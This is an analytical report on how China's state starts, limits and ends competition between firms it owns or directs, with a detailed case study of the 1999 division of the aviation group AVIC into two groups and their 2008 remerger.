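# How China manages rivalry between its state aviation firms and between its AI companies

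## How the Chinese state can start, limit and end competition between firms

State-managed competition is rivalry between firms in which the state decides who may compete, over what, and when the contest ends. The Chinese government has long practised it among companies it owns outright, including telephone carriers, airlines, shipbuilders and fighter aircraft makers. In 1999 it split the state aviation company, AVIC, into two groups so that they would compete, and in 2008 it merged them again. Since 2017 it has also named several artificial intelligence firms as national champions, which are firms the state favours as leaders in an industry or technology, whether or not it owns them.

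When two private airlines compete for a route, one set of shareholders gains what the other loses, but a government that owns both airlines takes both the gain and the loss. It also pays for two head offices and two sales forces while they compete, so it needs a good reason to allow the competition.

As owner, China's central government can choose the chairmen of two competing state firms, merge the firms over their managers' objections, or give the loser's factory to the winner. An ordinary market regulator has none of these powers, though it can fine firms, block a merger and occasionally force a sale. The central government also writes the industry's rules and controls the largest banks.

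### The owner and its hundred companies

Most of the central government's industrial companies belong to the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, or SASAC. It began in 2003 with 189 firms, according to Leutert's *Firm Control* (2018), a study of how the Communist Party governs state companies. Mergers have since reduced the number. *China’s Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a report by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, lists 117 firms in 2012, 97 in 2022 and 100 in July 2025. A new chemicals group brought the total to 101 on 2 December 2026, according to Securities Times' *国务院批准，央企“上新”！*. These firms are called central enterprises. The central government owns them, and the Party appoints their top managers. Each has a holding company that SASAC wholly owns and often 100 to 200 member companies beneath it, some of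 them with outside shareholders.

Several bodies share the state's role as owner. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves the creation of a central enterprise. The Party's Central Organisation Department picks the heads of the most important ones (53 firms in 2012), and SASAC picks the rest. The heads of those core firms hold the rank of vice-minister, only one step below the minister who runs SASAC, which helps to explain why SASAC has not always got its way. According to Leutert, state firms outgrew SASAC's ability to supervise them in the 2000s. The average central enterprise had 82 subsidiaries in 2003 and 191 in 2010. Under Xi Jinping, the Party has regained much of the control lost in that period, largely through appointments.

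In *We Are the (National) Champions*, Lin and Milhaupt use an idea from the economist Mancur Olson to explain why the Chinese state would care about more than the profit of each firm it owns. They treat the managers of the state sector as an "encompassing organization", a coalition that owns so much of a society that it has a stake in how productive the whole society is. On that view, a loss at one company can be worth accepting if it improves the industry.

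Provinces and cities have the same arrangement on a smaller scale, each with its own state assets commission and companies. *人大常委会丨国有资产法草案二审稿完善多项规定* (Shen, 2026) reports that a draft law on state assets, which legislators took up in November 2026, would have the State Council act as owner of the large firms on which the economy and national security depend. Local governments own much of the rest. For example, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing SOEs build up new quality productive forces* (2026) describes the city's state firms working on AI infrastructure and robotics.

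Local governments also support firms they don't own, with cheap land, subsidies and money from investment funds. Local officials need to follow Beijing's priorities to win promotion, and they also have to protect local jobs. So when Beijing announces that an industry matters, many places build up the same industry at once. DiPippo and colleagues argue that these duplicate subsidy races contribute to overcapacity. The central government didn't design this rivalry, and it is harder to stop than a contest between two centrally owned state enterprises.

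### Six levers

The state influences competition most directly through appointments, because the chairman of a central enterprise is also an official whose next job depends on the Party. In October 2025 the chairman of China Unicom, a state telephone carrier, became chairman and Party chief of its larger rival China Mobile (Caixin, *China Mobile Names China Unicom Chief as New Chairman*, 2025). Such moves are routine, and Leutert found 14 from the top of one core central enterprise to the top of another in the ten years to 2012, and 19 in the next five. In 2016 the heads of Dongfang Electric and Harbin Electric, which both make power-station equipment, swapped jobs.

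Rotating chairmen between competing firms probably softens rivalry, because a chairman who may soon run the competitor has little reason to ruin it. This is an inference, and Leutert gives other motives for the practice: to stop managers from building a private power base, to ease a corruption inquiry, or to prepare a merger. But Caixin's *Does Executive Shuffle at Telcos Signal Consolidation?* (2018) drew a similar conclusion after an earlier reshuffle in the telephone industry, advising readers to think of the three carriers and their regulator as something like a single unit.

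The state also sets the boundaries of firms. It created the chemicals group by announcement in December 2026, and Global Times' *China establishes new centrally administered SOE in specialty chemicals sector* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no details of the group's business scope, assets or management. The government can use the same power to split one company into two and decide which factories and laboratories each gets.

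The government uses licensing to control which other companies may enter an industry. In 2006 the State Council listed seven industries in which the state would keep "absolute control": defence, electricity, petroleum, telecommunications, coal, aviation and shipping. Companies in those industries compete only with firms the government has admitted.

The state can also use capital to influence competition. In October 2025 SASAC launched a 51 billion yuan fund, with money from central enterprises, for strategic fields such as AI and quantum technology. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026) describes the wider system as a tournament in which firms compete for state-controlled resources and the winners get preferential access to several of them at once. The paper covers how officials designed the system but does not test whether it picks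 good firms.

The state can end a competition between firms by choosing whose products to buy. It gives priority in public procurement to the small manufacturers it has designated as "Little Giants", of which there were about 14,600 by late 2024. It has far more influence as a buyer of fighter aircraft, because the Chinese military is the only domestic customer and decides which design survives by choosing which one to order.

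Finally, the state, as owner, can order a merger. In 2016 it combined two steelmakers, Baosteel and Wuhan Iron and Steel, into China Baowu, which later absorbed several more. An older text of the company law, *Companies Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), gives the state assets body the shareholders' powers in a wholly state-owned company. The body may delegate some of these powers to the board, but not decisions on merger, division or dissolution.

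Whole-company mergers are the visible part of a broader reorganization of state firms. Central enterprises have carried out more than 1,100 integration projects since the start of 2025, involving assets of about 6.8 trillion yuan, according to Economic Daily's *央企专业化整合更趋“强优新”* (2026). Many pool a single line of business that several groups had each run. The state can also leave the firms separate and tell them to work together. On 2 December 2026, SASAC set up nine new joint innovation groups of central enterprises in fields including robotics and quantum technology, according to Dai's *国务院国资委启动“十五五”中央企业创新联合体升级行动* (2026).

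### Owned firms and directed firms

All six levers work on AVIC, because the central government owns it. Most of the AI champions are not state enterprises. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a private hedge fund. DiPippo and colleagues list Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu, iFlytek, SenseTime and Tencent as major firms outside SASAC's control. They add that many such listed companies take money from state funds but still run themselves. They see a deliberate division of labour, in which state firms hold heavy and security-sensitive industries and private firms take the fast-moving ones, including AI.

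The Party can influence private firms too. By 2018, half of them had Party units, according to a Chinese survey that DiPippo and colleagues cite. State bodies sometimes hold "special management shares", small stakes that give them disproportionate influence. Regulators can also be severe. After Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in 2020, the authorities halted the stock market listing of its payments affiliate, Ant Group, and forced Ant to restructure. The next year they fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan for demanding exclusivity and blocked a merger of two game-streaming companies, Huya and Douyu, that Tencent had backed.

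In that last case, the state blocked a merger between private firms. It has many ways to do this but no simple way to order private firms to merge.

| Lever | AVIC | Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | The Party appoints and rotates them | Founders and boards choose them; the Party has influence inside many firms |
| Boundaries | The State Council decides | Regulators can block a deal or force a restructuring |
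| Entry | The state decides who may build military aircraft | The state licenses services but has let many firms in |
| Capital | The state is the owner and main financier | Mostly private money, with some state funds |
| Purchasing | The military is the main customer for combat aircraft | Mostly commercial customers |
| Merger | The owner can order it | The state has no controlling vote and would have to press or persuade |

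### What a second team tells the owner, and what it costs

The best argument for paying two companies to do the same job is that the owner can judge each one by comparing it with the other. Suppose a design team delivers a fighter three years late and its director blames the engine supplier. The owner cannot tell whether this is true. But if a second team using the same engine delivers only one year late, the engine cannot explain the two-year difference.

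Each team's delay can be written as the sum of a part *s* from a shared cause and a part of its own, *a* for one team and *b* for the other. The difference between the delays is (*s* + *a*) − (*s* + *b*) = *a* − *b*. The shared part cancels out, so the owner can compare the teams without knowing how bad the engine was. Economists call this yardstick competition. It is most useful to an owner with no share price or free market to consult, and a ministry buying weapons is roughly in that position.

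The method works only if the teams face similar conditions, so that the comparison is fair, and the owner acts on what it learns. It also fails if both directors quietly agree to put in less effort, because *a* and *b* then rise together and the difference stays at zero.

A second team also reduces the risk of failure. Suppose a working product is worth 100 to the state, each team costs 20, and each has an independent 50% chance of success. One team is worth 50 on average and costs 20, a net gain of 30. With two teams, the chance that both fail is 25%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. The two teams are together worth 75 on average and cost 40, a net gain of 35, which is only 5 more than with one team.

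| Arrangement | Chance of at least one success | Average cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| Two independent teams | 75% | 40 | 35 |
| Two teams sharing too few engineers (40% chance each) | 64% | 40 | 24 |
| Two teams that always fail together | 50% | 40 | 10 |
| Two teams, with an early trial and only one finished | 75% | 21.25 | 53.75 |

The third row shows the usual complaint about duplication: if the country has a limited number of good engine designers, dividing them makes both teams worse. In this example, the advantage of two teams disappears once each team's chance of success falls below about 45%. The fourth row covers teams that copy each other or depend on the same faulty part. Even a mild overlap can eliminate this advantage, as happens here if the chance that both fail rises from 25% to 30%.

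The last row assumes that a trial costing 5 per team shows for certain which designs will work, and that the owner then pays another 15 to finish one good design. Real trials are never that clear, and a single team would also gain from a trial (its net gain would be 37.5). Still, a second team adds 16.25 with the trial, compared with 5 without it. This is the reasoning behind the parallel-team contest, or *saima* ("horse racing"), in which the state funds several teams for one task and drops the weaker ones. Most of the benefit depends on someone being willing to drop them.

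SASAC currently leans against duplication. In November 2026 its deputy head, Li Zhen, told state firms to aim their integration projects at weak points in supply chains, scattered innovation resources and competition between similar businesses (Wang, 2026, *新一轮国资国企改革全面实施 国资委要求防止“救助型”并购*). He also warned them against rushing into new industries together and creating more "involution" (*neijuan*), the Chinese term for competition so intense that it destroys profits without improving the product. In mergers, he said, the more innovative firm should lead, rather than the larger firm absorbing the smaller as in the past, and companies should beware of mergers that are really rescues.

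### Four questions for every case

State-managed contests differ widely between industries, and official explanations of why a contest began or ended often lack detail. Four questions make it possible to compare the cases.

1. **Who drew the boundary between the rivals?** Beijing may have cut one company in two, several provinces may each have built their own, or private founders may have started firms without asking. A government can most easily undo a boundary that it drew itself.
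2. **Who picked the winner?** It might be a paying customer, a ministry, the military or the Party's personnel office. If officials share out the orders so that nobody goes hungry, they have paid for two teams and thrown away the comparison.
3. **What happened to the loser?** Some losers close, some receive a consolation project, and some disappear into the winner with their staff and debts intact. Managers who expect a rescue have less to fear from losing, which is one reason to take Li's warning seriously.
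4. **What ended the rivalry?** An order from above can end it, and so can exhaustion or the arrival of a stronger foreign competitor. Sometimes a merger changes the name on the gate while the same two design teams go on fighting for the same money inside.

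## The 1999 division of AVIC into two groups

Aviation Industries of China (AVIC) was six years old when the government divided it in 1999. Before 1993 it had been part of the Ministry of Aerospace, which the government formed in 1988 from separate ministries for aviation and space. Medeiros, Cliff and colleagues (2005) call many of these earlier reorganisations cosmetic in *A New Direction for China's Defense Industry*, a RAND study for the US Air Force. Civilian ministries that merged often kept their separate headquarters, and a ministry that became a company might do little more than retitle its minister "general manager". The researchers thought the defence ministries had probably behaved the same way.

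The government had also changed who bought the weapons, which was one reason to expect the 1999 division to be more than another change of names.

### A separate buyer

Until 1998 the Commission on Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (COSTIND) stood between the military and the arms factories. It had military and civilian staff and reported both to the State Council and to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. According to RAND's 2005 study, the factories' interests usually prevailed. The military sometimes had to buy weapons it didn't need and couldn't use, because those were what the factories could make. Deliveries were often late or defective. Medeiros (2004), in *Analyzing China's Defense Industries and the Implications for Chinese Military Modernization*, told a US congressional commission that officials used to decide who would build what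 by order or by bargaining between ministries. Making a better product therefore did little for a firm's orders or profits.

In March 1998 the government abolished COSTIND and gave its name to a new civilian agency under the State Council. The new COSTIND regulated the arms companies and could pay for factory upgrades, but it had no money to buy weapons. That money went to the General Armament Department, which the military set up that April with staff from the old COSTIND and from the equipment offices of the General Staff and General Logistics departments. The department managed each weapon from research to retirement. It approved designs and prototypes, decided when production could start and ran the test bases.

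This separation mattered for the 1999 division because two aircraft companies can hardly compete for a customer whose decisions they control. But it was incomplete. COSTIND still coordinated negotiations when several companies bid for the same contract, and RAND found that the two agencies' struggle for influence delayed some projects.

Officials wanted the new system to have "four mechanisms" (*sige jizhi*): competition, evaluation, supervision and encouragement. The four depend on one another, because a buyer gains from having two suppliers only if it can test what they make, watch how they carry out the contract and reward the better one.

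Some of these measures existed long before they were effective. The military had stationed representatives in arms factories for about 20 years to check quality, but there were too few of them, many lacked technical training, and those who stayed long tended to side with the factory. The authorities did punish some failures. In July 2003 they fired the quality managers of three aerospace units that had made poor products and filed deceptive quality reports, and they fined lower-ranking staff.

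Jiang Zemin, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, did not sign new procurement regulations until October 2002, more than three years after the division of AVIC. More detailed provisions followed from December 2003. One purpose was to speed up competitive bidding. The government's 2004 defence white paper listed open bidding, invited bidding and competitive bargaining among the military's methods of buying equipment, but Medeiros had said earlier that year that it was unclear how far the regulations were being applied.

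### Five companies become ten

In July 1999 the government divided each of its five big defence companies into two groups. These companies covered nuclear technology, aviation, missiles and space, shipbuilding, and ground weapons. The aviation company became China Aviation Industry Corporation I and II, or AVIC I and AVIC II.

The plan had been public for months. Early in the year, Flight International (1999), citing the official newspaper China Daily, reported that the aim was to "break up monopolies" and that the two groups would operate independently. AVIC's president, Zhu Yuli, said they would "compete and co-operate". The likely model was the oil and chemical industry, which the government had reorganised the year before into two giants that each produced both oil and chemicals.

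Premier Zhu Rongji listed "moderate competition" among five aims for the defence reforms. The other four were to separate the state's functions from those of companies, concentrate scientific resources on weapons, improve the industry's layout and reduce its losses. Liu Jibin, who ran the new COSTIND, said each old company had become two groups of roughly equal capability, and "proper competition" would make both more efficient.

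The missile industry offers a clue to how much competition counted as moderate. In May 1999 its trade newspaper, China Space News, explained that the two new missile groups would compete in their "systems of organization" and "operational mechanisms", not in their products. RAND's researchers took this to mean that each group would try its own way of running things and learn from the other's mistakes. They remarked that a government might do this with two of its own agencies, and that it had little to do with a free market. This arrangement is close to yardstick competition, which can work even if the two firms never bid against each other.

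### What each group received

Later in 1999, after speaking to both groups in Beijing, Jeziorski set out the division of assets in Flight International.

| | AVIC I | AVIC II |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprises, including research institutes | 104 | 79 |
| Research institutes | 31 | 3 |
| Staff | 281,000 | 220,000 |

Staff were split fairly evenly, with 56% in AVIC I, but AVIC I had much more ability to develop aircraft because it had 31 of the 34 research institutes and almost all the combat aircraft. Cui De Gang, AVIC II's head of marketing, estimated that only about 11% of his group's business was in aerospace, with the rest in vehicles, construction and textiles. RAND's study gives similar figures for AVIC II's output, with about 10% in aviation and 75% in vehicles. In 1999 the group sold 184,000 cars and motorcycles, including more than half of the minicars sold in China.

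AVIC I also had businesses outside aviation. In 1997, before the split, AVIC earned 80% of its revenue outside aviation, and Chengdu Aircraft, one of AVIC I's two fighter makers, also produced washing machines and equipment for making cardboard boxes.

Published staff totals for the industry differ because they date from different years. AVIC had about 500,000 employees in early 1999, according to Flight International, and the two groups together had 501,000 later that year. RAND's total of 450,000 comes from sources dated 2002 to 2004, including the groups' brochures from November 2002, and is about 10% lower. The defence analyst Richard Bitzinger reported a cut of the same size in *The PRC's Defense Industry* (China Brief, 2005), and thought the groups had probably achieved it through retirements and resignations. AVIC had reportedly planned in 1998 to shed between 50,000 and 100,000 workers,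 so the cut of about 50,000 only just reached the bottom of that range.

The enterprise counts are harder to reconcile. Flight International reported 100 companies, 30 research institutes and seven laboratories in the old AVIC, while the two new groups listed 183 units between them. The sources probably differ on which small subsidiaries they include.

### Where the two groups could meet

Whether AVIC I and AVIC II could compete depended mostly on which factories had gone where.

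| Product | AVIC I | AVIC II | Room for competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | Shenyang, Chengdu | None | None |
| Bombers and attack aircraft | Xi'an (H-6, JH-7) | Hongdu (Q-5) | Very little |
| Helicopters | None | Harbin, Changhe | None |
| Jet trainers | Guizhou | Hongdu | Direct |
| Turboprop transports | Xi'an (Y-7) | Shaanxi (Y-8), Harbin (Y-12) | Partial, as sizes differ |
| Engines | Mainly jet engines for combat aircraft | Mainly propeller and helicopter engines | Small |
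| Airborne systems | Yes | Yes | Possible |

An air force that wanted a new fighter could buy one only from AVIC I. Shenyang made heavy twin-engine fighters and Chengdu made light single-engine ones, and the government put both companies in that group, where their rivalry continued. If the government had wanted the two groups to compete for fighter orders, it could have given one fighter maker to each. AVIC II faced just as little competition from AVIC I in helicopters. AVIC II's one combat jet, the Q-5 attack aircraft, descended from a Soviet fighter of the 1950s and was no threat to the newer JH-7 fighter-bomber from Xi'an.

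Both groups made turboprop transports, but a customer who needed one model could not easily use another instead. The Y-7 had two engines, the Y-8 was larger and had four, and Harbin's Y-12 was smaller than either.

The two groups also overlapped less in engines than it might seem, since an engine from one was rarely an alternative to an engine from the other. AVIC I had the Liming, Xi'an and Liyang factories, which made turbojets for fighters and bombers, and Liming was developing a more efficient turbofan. AVIC II's most important engine maker, South Aeroengine, made engines for transports and helicopters. AVIC II also had a former turbojet maker in Chengdu, but by 2005 it seemed to make only parts.

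Competition in airborne systems, such as radar and flight electronics, is harder to judge. Both groups could make them, and RAND's researchers thought competition to supply subsystems and components was "a distinct possibility", but gave no example. They also noted that the big aircraft factories bought from networks of local suppliers, which would have limited their choice.

That leaves jet trainers. AVIC II's Hongdu made the K-8, a basic trainer, and was developing the more advanced L-15 with help from the Russian company Yakovlev. AVIC I's Guizhou was promoting two advanced trainers of its own, the FTC-2000 and the LFC-16. Guizhou could no longer count on military orders, so it took its designs to market in search of investors. This is the clearest sign in the whole industry of a company behaving as though it might lose. (Bitzinger placed all trainer production in one group, but both Jeziorski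 and RAND list Guizhou's trainers under AVIC I.)

The split did not separate military from commercial aviation. AVIC II supplied military helicopters and transports, and AVIC I built civil airframes in Shanghai and Xi'an. This doesn't fit a 2011 report, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Some insight into the Chinese defense industry*, that describes each pair of groups as one for military customers and one for the commercial market.

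From 2002 the two groups also took different approaches to building small passenger jets. AVIC I was developing its own 70-seat aircraft, the ARJ21, with the central government paying 98% of the cost. In December 2002 AVIC II formed a joint venture with the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer to build Embraer's 30- to 50-seat jets under licence. The aircraft were different sizes, so they would have competed directly for few sales. But the state could compare one group's effort to design its own jet with the other's effort to learn from a foreign partner, which was about as close as the aviation industry came to a contest between ways of working.

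### Tang's doubts and Cui's case

Tang Xiaoping, AVIC I's director-general of marketing and international co-operation, told Jeziorski, "Frankly, I do not know how we will compete." He said the two groups had different specialities, and military contracts would still depend partly on who had a "special relationship" with the General Armament Department.

He expected no better from civil aviation, where the industry proposed new aircraft and the government allocated them to airlines with little regard for what the airlines needed. FlightGlobal, the magazine's website, gave an example from the same months. A factory in Shanghai had assembled two American-designed MD-90 airliners, and the aviation authority assigned them to Shenzhen Airlines, which flew no MD-90s and didn't want any. The following year the government placed them with China Northern, which already operated the type. This system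 gave aircraft companies little reason to please airlines, and Tang said that only the government could change it.

Cui was more hopeful and expected a different kind of competition, mostly over economic performance: "If one gets rich, it will push the other company to work harder." On this view the groups didn't need to sell the same things, because their managers and the officials above them would compare the results.

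The two groups worked in largely different markets, so comparing their profits would remove little of the effect of market conditions. Suppose AVIC I's profit is *m* + *a*, where *m* comes from military orders and *a* from how well its managers do, and AVIC II's is *c* + *b*, where *c* comes from the car market and *b* from its managers. The difference is (*m* − *c*) + (*a* − *b*), so strong minicar sales would make AVIC II look better run than it is. The owner could compare the groups fairly only in the few businesses that the government had left them in common.

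AVIC II's next steps give Cui's argument some support. In 2003 it put its main non-military businesses into a new company, AviChina, and listed it in Hong Kong, where the European aerospace company EADS took a 5% stake. AVIC II was the first of China's large defence groups to turn its main business into a shareholding company. This was a real difference in organisation, but the sources don't show that AVIC I's success or failure influenced it.

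### The evidence from 2000 to 2005

More than a year after the split, FlightGlobal found little evidence that the reform had made progress. Changes such as layoffs and plant sales needed government approval, and the government preferred an overstaffed industry to more unemployment. But FlightGlobal also cited industry observers who said the two groups "compete with each other significantly" for civil, defence and maintenance contracts. This is the strongest statement in favour of the reform from those years. It is hard to check, because FlightGlobal named neither the observers nor any contract, and complained that officials would say very little.

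RAND's study went much deeper. The researchers compared military aircraft with missiles, ships and information technology, looking at the firms' money, staff, access to foreign technology, exposure to competition and products. They used Chinese newspapers and trade journals, Western defence magazines, company brochures and conversations with officials. They had little information about how the government chose its suppliers, which is the most important question here, so they inferred much about competition from which companies made which products.

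Missiles are the most useful comparison, because the government split that industry at the same time. The 1999 split put the developers of two rival short-range ballistic missiles, the DF-15 and the DF-11, in different groups. Both missiles gained in range and accuracy, and in November 2004 a third maker showed a competing design. Even there, competition was weak, since the military seems to have bought both missiles instead of choosing the better one. Hongdu, the AVIC II company, also made anti-ship missiles, and one of the missile groups was at least as clear a competitor in that business as any it had in AVIC I.

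In shipbuilding, both new groups built many kinds of ship and competed for customers at home and abroad, though the state managed naval orders more closely. Chinese shipyards had been selling to foreign buyers since the 1980s, and RAND credited much of their progress to that experience. In information technology, the military bought from commercial firms that were already competing for civilian customers and had never been part of the official defence industry.

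Aviation had made the least progress of the four. The aircraft, missile and ship industries all split in the same way in the same month, so the split alone can't explain why aircraft lagged. Exposure to outside customers and rivals fits the pattern better, although four industries are too few to prove it and they differed in many other ways. Missiles, for instance, had been a political priority for decades.

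RAND's researchers found that competition within the aviation industry was limited at almost every stage. A design institute, the state research organisation that designs an aircraft, is usually paired with a particular factory. The institutes reportedly handed over their blueprints without payment, so they earned nothing extra from a design that was cheap to build or sold well. A 1999 editorial in China's Science and Technology Daily, which Acquisition Talk also quotes, complained that designers "have nothing to do with the subsequent harvest". The institutes depended on contracts for part of their income, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the institutes had to compete for these contracts or were simply given the work in their speciality.

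Losing didn't seem to hurt Shenyang much either, so its example was a weak warning to other companies. China had been buying Russian Su-27 fighters, which were far better than Shenyang's own J-8. Shenyang then got the job of assembling Su-27s in China, under a 1996 licence for up to 200 aircraft, while still making the J-8. RAND's researchers wrote that it had in effect received a monopoly on heavy fighters.

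AVIC I and AVIC II were also still sharing a compound at 67 Jiaodaokou Nandajie in Beijing, with their offices intermingled, when one of the researchers visited in September 2003. This arrangement wouldn't have prevented them from competing, but few serious rivals would choose it.

Bitzinger, also writing in 2005, was harsher. He found that the General Armament Department apparently still didn't use competitive bidding for major weapons, that few arms factories had closed or merged, and that with few exceptions the new groups didn't compete for military work. He suspected that the government had never intended them to compete.

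The two accounts agree on most of the facts about aviation and differ mainly over what the reforms would achieve. RAND's researchers expected the changes of 1998 and 1999 to have a lasting effect on the arms industry, while Bitzinger thought recent progress had come "despite" them. Bitzinger is more convincing about the aircraft that had appeared by 2005, and RAND's own dates support him. Work on the JH-7 began in 1981 and on the J-10, Chengdu's new fighter, in about 1988, so neither aircraft exists because of the split. The official equipment budget had grown from 5 billion yuan in 1990 to 64.8 billion in 2003. With that much new money, China would probably have produced better aircraft whether it had one aviation company or two. RAND's researchers admitted that they couldn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the reforms.

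### Competition hardly created

The government never set up competition between the two groups for the most expensive and important products. AVIC I had no rival in fighters and AVIC II had none in helicopters, and bidding rules could not have changed that unless the government also moved factories from one group to the other. The 1999 division therefore does not show that China tried competition between two aviation companies and that it failed.

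The two groups may have competed more than outsiders could see. Contracts for parts and repairs rarely make the news, and Flight's anonymous observers may have known about some. But competing for maintenance work is very different from offering rival fighters to an air force that can refuse one of them.

After 1998 the military controlled its own purchasing money, which was probably a more important change than the division of AVIC. RAND's researchers believed that the military's wishes now decided what it bought, and they suggested watching the FC-1 to see how independent it was. Chengdu was developing this cheap light fighter with Pakistan, largely for export, and it was expected to be less capable than the J-10. If the Chinese air force had to order it anyway to reassure foreign customers, the military was still not free to choose. In 2005 the air force was reportedly still evaluating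 the aircraft.

Six years after the split, the contest between the trainers was also undecided. Hongdu expected to begin series production of the L-15 in 2007, and Guizhou was still looking for buyers for the FTC-2000. Trainers were the only area where AVIC I and AVIC II were clearly offering similar jets to the same customer.

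## The 2008 remerger and what was separated out again

The Chinese government reunited AVIC I and AVIC II in November 2008, nine years after it had divided them. Six months earlier, it had separated the industry's most ambitious civil project, a large airliner, from the rest of the industry and given it to a new company in Shanghai.

### From January talks to a November launch

The airliner project began before the merger plan. While AVIC I was still developing its ARJ21 regional jet, the State Council asked both groups to study whether China could build an aircraft with at least 150 seats, as Ionides and Francis reported in Flight International. On 26 February 2007 Premier Wen Jiabao chaired the meeting that approved the programme and a separate company to run it, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal. Later that year the two groups began to separate their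 civil businesses from their military ones. One reason, according to FlightGlobal, was that some Western firms were not allowed to do business with Chinese defence companies.

News of a possible merger came out in January 2008. Gu Huizhong, a vice-president of AVIC I, said COSTIND and other agencies were working on a restructuring plan (domain-b, *AVIC Group set for restructuring*, 2008). Xinhua, the official news agency, called the talks "only exploratory", and state media mentioned the option of combining only the civil businesses.

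The airliner company, Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC), opened in Shanghai on 11 May. On 16 June Xinhua (2008) reported that the government had approved a preparation group for the merger, led by AVIC I's general manager, and that the new company would probably open in July. Flight International still couldn't tell whether the new company would include the military factories. The company did not open in July, and SASAC's *Aviation Industry Corporation of China* (2016) gives its founding date as 6 November.

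The merged company went back to the name AVIC. An official history published that week in Huanqiu's *中航集团正式成立 致力体制创新打造航空强国* (2008) counted 12 changes to the industry's management system in 57 years, or about one every five years.

### The reasons officials gave

An expert at the State Council's Development Research Center told Xinhua that having two groups makes it hard to pool resources and "gives rise to redundant projects". Yuen Liben, an adviser to AVIC I, said in the South China Morning Post's *Avic firms reuniting to form aircraft manufacturing giant* that "from the very beginning the two firms should not have been split up." He said the government had hoped that competition would improve the technology, but that China was behind the West and dispersing its resources only weakened both companies.

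Yuen was advising the larger group, whose general manager was about to run the merged company, so he was hardly neutral. He also treated the previous nine years as a trial of competition, which they had hardly been. A foreign executive quoted in Jamestown Foundation's *Fusing Chinese Commercial and Military Aviation Industries* agreed that the 1999 split had brought no significant economic benefit, but blamed the lack of foreign competition. (Foreign executives have their own reasons to want the Chinese market opened.)

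Size was another reason. In *Remaking Cinderella*, Cheung (2010) told a US congressional commission that the two groups had been too small to compete with Boeing, Lockheed Martin or EADS, the parent company of Airbus. China also expected to need more than 2,000 passenger jets over the next 20 years and wanted to buy fewer of them from Boeing and Airbus.

Some Western analysts suspected that the merger had a military purpose. In Defense News' *Chinese Aviation Merger May Portend Military Applications* (2009), the writer Thomas Kane recalled that the German air force had once used a passenger aircraft programme to develop bombers. Skills pass from civil to military work, but Kane offered no evidence that the government merged the two groups for this reason.

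### Few duplicated projects on record

Xinhua's expert didn't name any redundant projects, and few are easy to find. The one clear case is a pair of trainers, Guizhou's FTC-2000 and Hongdu's L-15. In 2006 both were about to enter evaluation by the air force, which was due to decide late in 2007 (Flight International, 2006). In 2004 a Guizhou engineer had conceded that China might choose the L-15, but he thought his own aircraft had an advantage because it was cheaper and had already flown (Flight International).

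The merger didn't end this duplication. The air force flies a version of the L-15 called the JL-10. In Global Times (2025), an aviation editor was still comparing the L-15 with a newer FTC-2000, and described both as suitable for training and combat.

The two groups also clashed over regional jets. Tang Xiaoping, the AVIC I manager who had doubted in 1999 that the groups would compete, was running its airliner subsidiary by 2003. He told Sobie, a Flight International reporter, that there had been "arguments internally" before the government let AVIC II build Embraer jets. But the Embraer venture duplicated little, since the state had committed only $12 million to it, compared with $600 million for the ARJ21. AVIC I's own projects overlapped more closely. In 2002 it signed a tentative agreement to assemble Bombardier jets with 70 and 86 seats, while it was developing the ARJ21 with 79 to 99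 (FlightGlobal). Tang later said the Bombardier talks were dead.

The most important dispute, over who would build the large aircraft, didn't follow the boundary between the groups. In *The Strategic Significance, Implementation Bottleneck and Reform Proposals of the Large Aircraft Project* (2010), Hu Siyuan, a professor at China's National Defence University, described struggles between military and civil aircraft, between Shanghai and Xi'an, and between large airliners and regional jets. Hu quoted a comparison of the project to the flesh of the monk Tang, a pilgrim in a classic Chinese novel whom every demon wants to eat.

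The main aircraft factories in Shanghai and Xi'an both belonged to AVIC I, so merging it with AVIC II couldn't settle the choice between them. The government gave each city a project instead. In 2008 one organisation started work on the civil aircraft in Shanghai and another on a military transport in Xi'an.

### How far the airliner explains the merger

*China's Defense Industry on the Path of Reform* (Mulvenon and Tyroler-Cooper, 2009) connects the merger directly to the creation of COMAC. The timing supports this link, and so does the fact that aviation was the only one of the five industries divided in 1999 that the government reunited in 2008. Officials could have complained about dispersed resources in any of the five, but only aviation had a national airliner to build. However, aviation had also made less progress than missiles or shipbuilding, which might have been enough reason to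 reunite it.

The airliner project doesn't explain why the government merged everything. COMAC already existed by then, and the new AVIC was only going to supply it with parts. Combining just the civil businesses, as state media had suggested in January, would have helped the project without involving the fighter or helicopter businesses.

An AVIC II official told Xinhua that pooling the two groups' shares in COMAC and in Airbus's factory in Tianjin would give the merged company more influence over both. The Jamestown Foundation's figures for COMAC's starting capital show that the gain there was modest.

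| Shareholder | Capital (billion yuan) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Central government, through SASAC | 6 | 32% |
| Shanghai city government | 5 | 26% |
| AVIC I | 4 | 21% |
| AVIC II | 1 | 5% |
| Baosteel, Chinalco and Sinochem | 1 each | 16% together |

AVIC I and AVIC II together held 26% of COMAC, the same as Shanghai and less than the central government. This makes it hard to accept Mulvenon and Tyroler-Cooper's description of COMAC as under AVIC's umbrella.

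The airliner therefore explains the timing of the reform well, but its scope less well. The foreign executive thought the main aim was to simplify the industry, "particularly concerning military business". The new company's structure suggests he was at least partly right.

### Factories sorted by product

Perrett (2008) explained in *China Repackages Aerospace Industry* that each of the old groups had loosely managed a range of plants that rarely worked closely together. The new AVIC regrouped the plants into six businesses.

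| Business | Main factories and institutes | Group before 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport aircraft | Civil plants in Xi'an, Chengdu and Shenyang | AVIC I |
| Defence | Chengdu and Shenyang fighters, Xi'an's military work, Hongdu | AVIC I, except Hongdu |
| Helicopters (Avicopter) | Harbin, Changhe, Jingdezhen | AVIC II |
| Engines | Liming, Xi'an, Chengdu, Zhuzhou | Both |
| General aviation | Guizhou, Shijiazhuang | Both |
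| Airborne systems | About 40 factories and institutes | Both |

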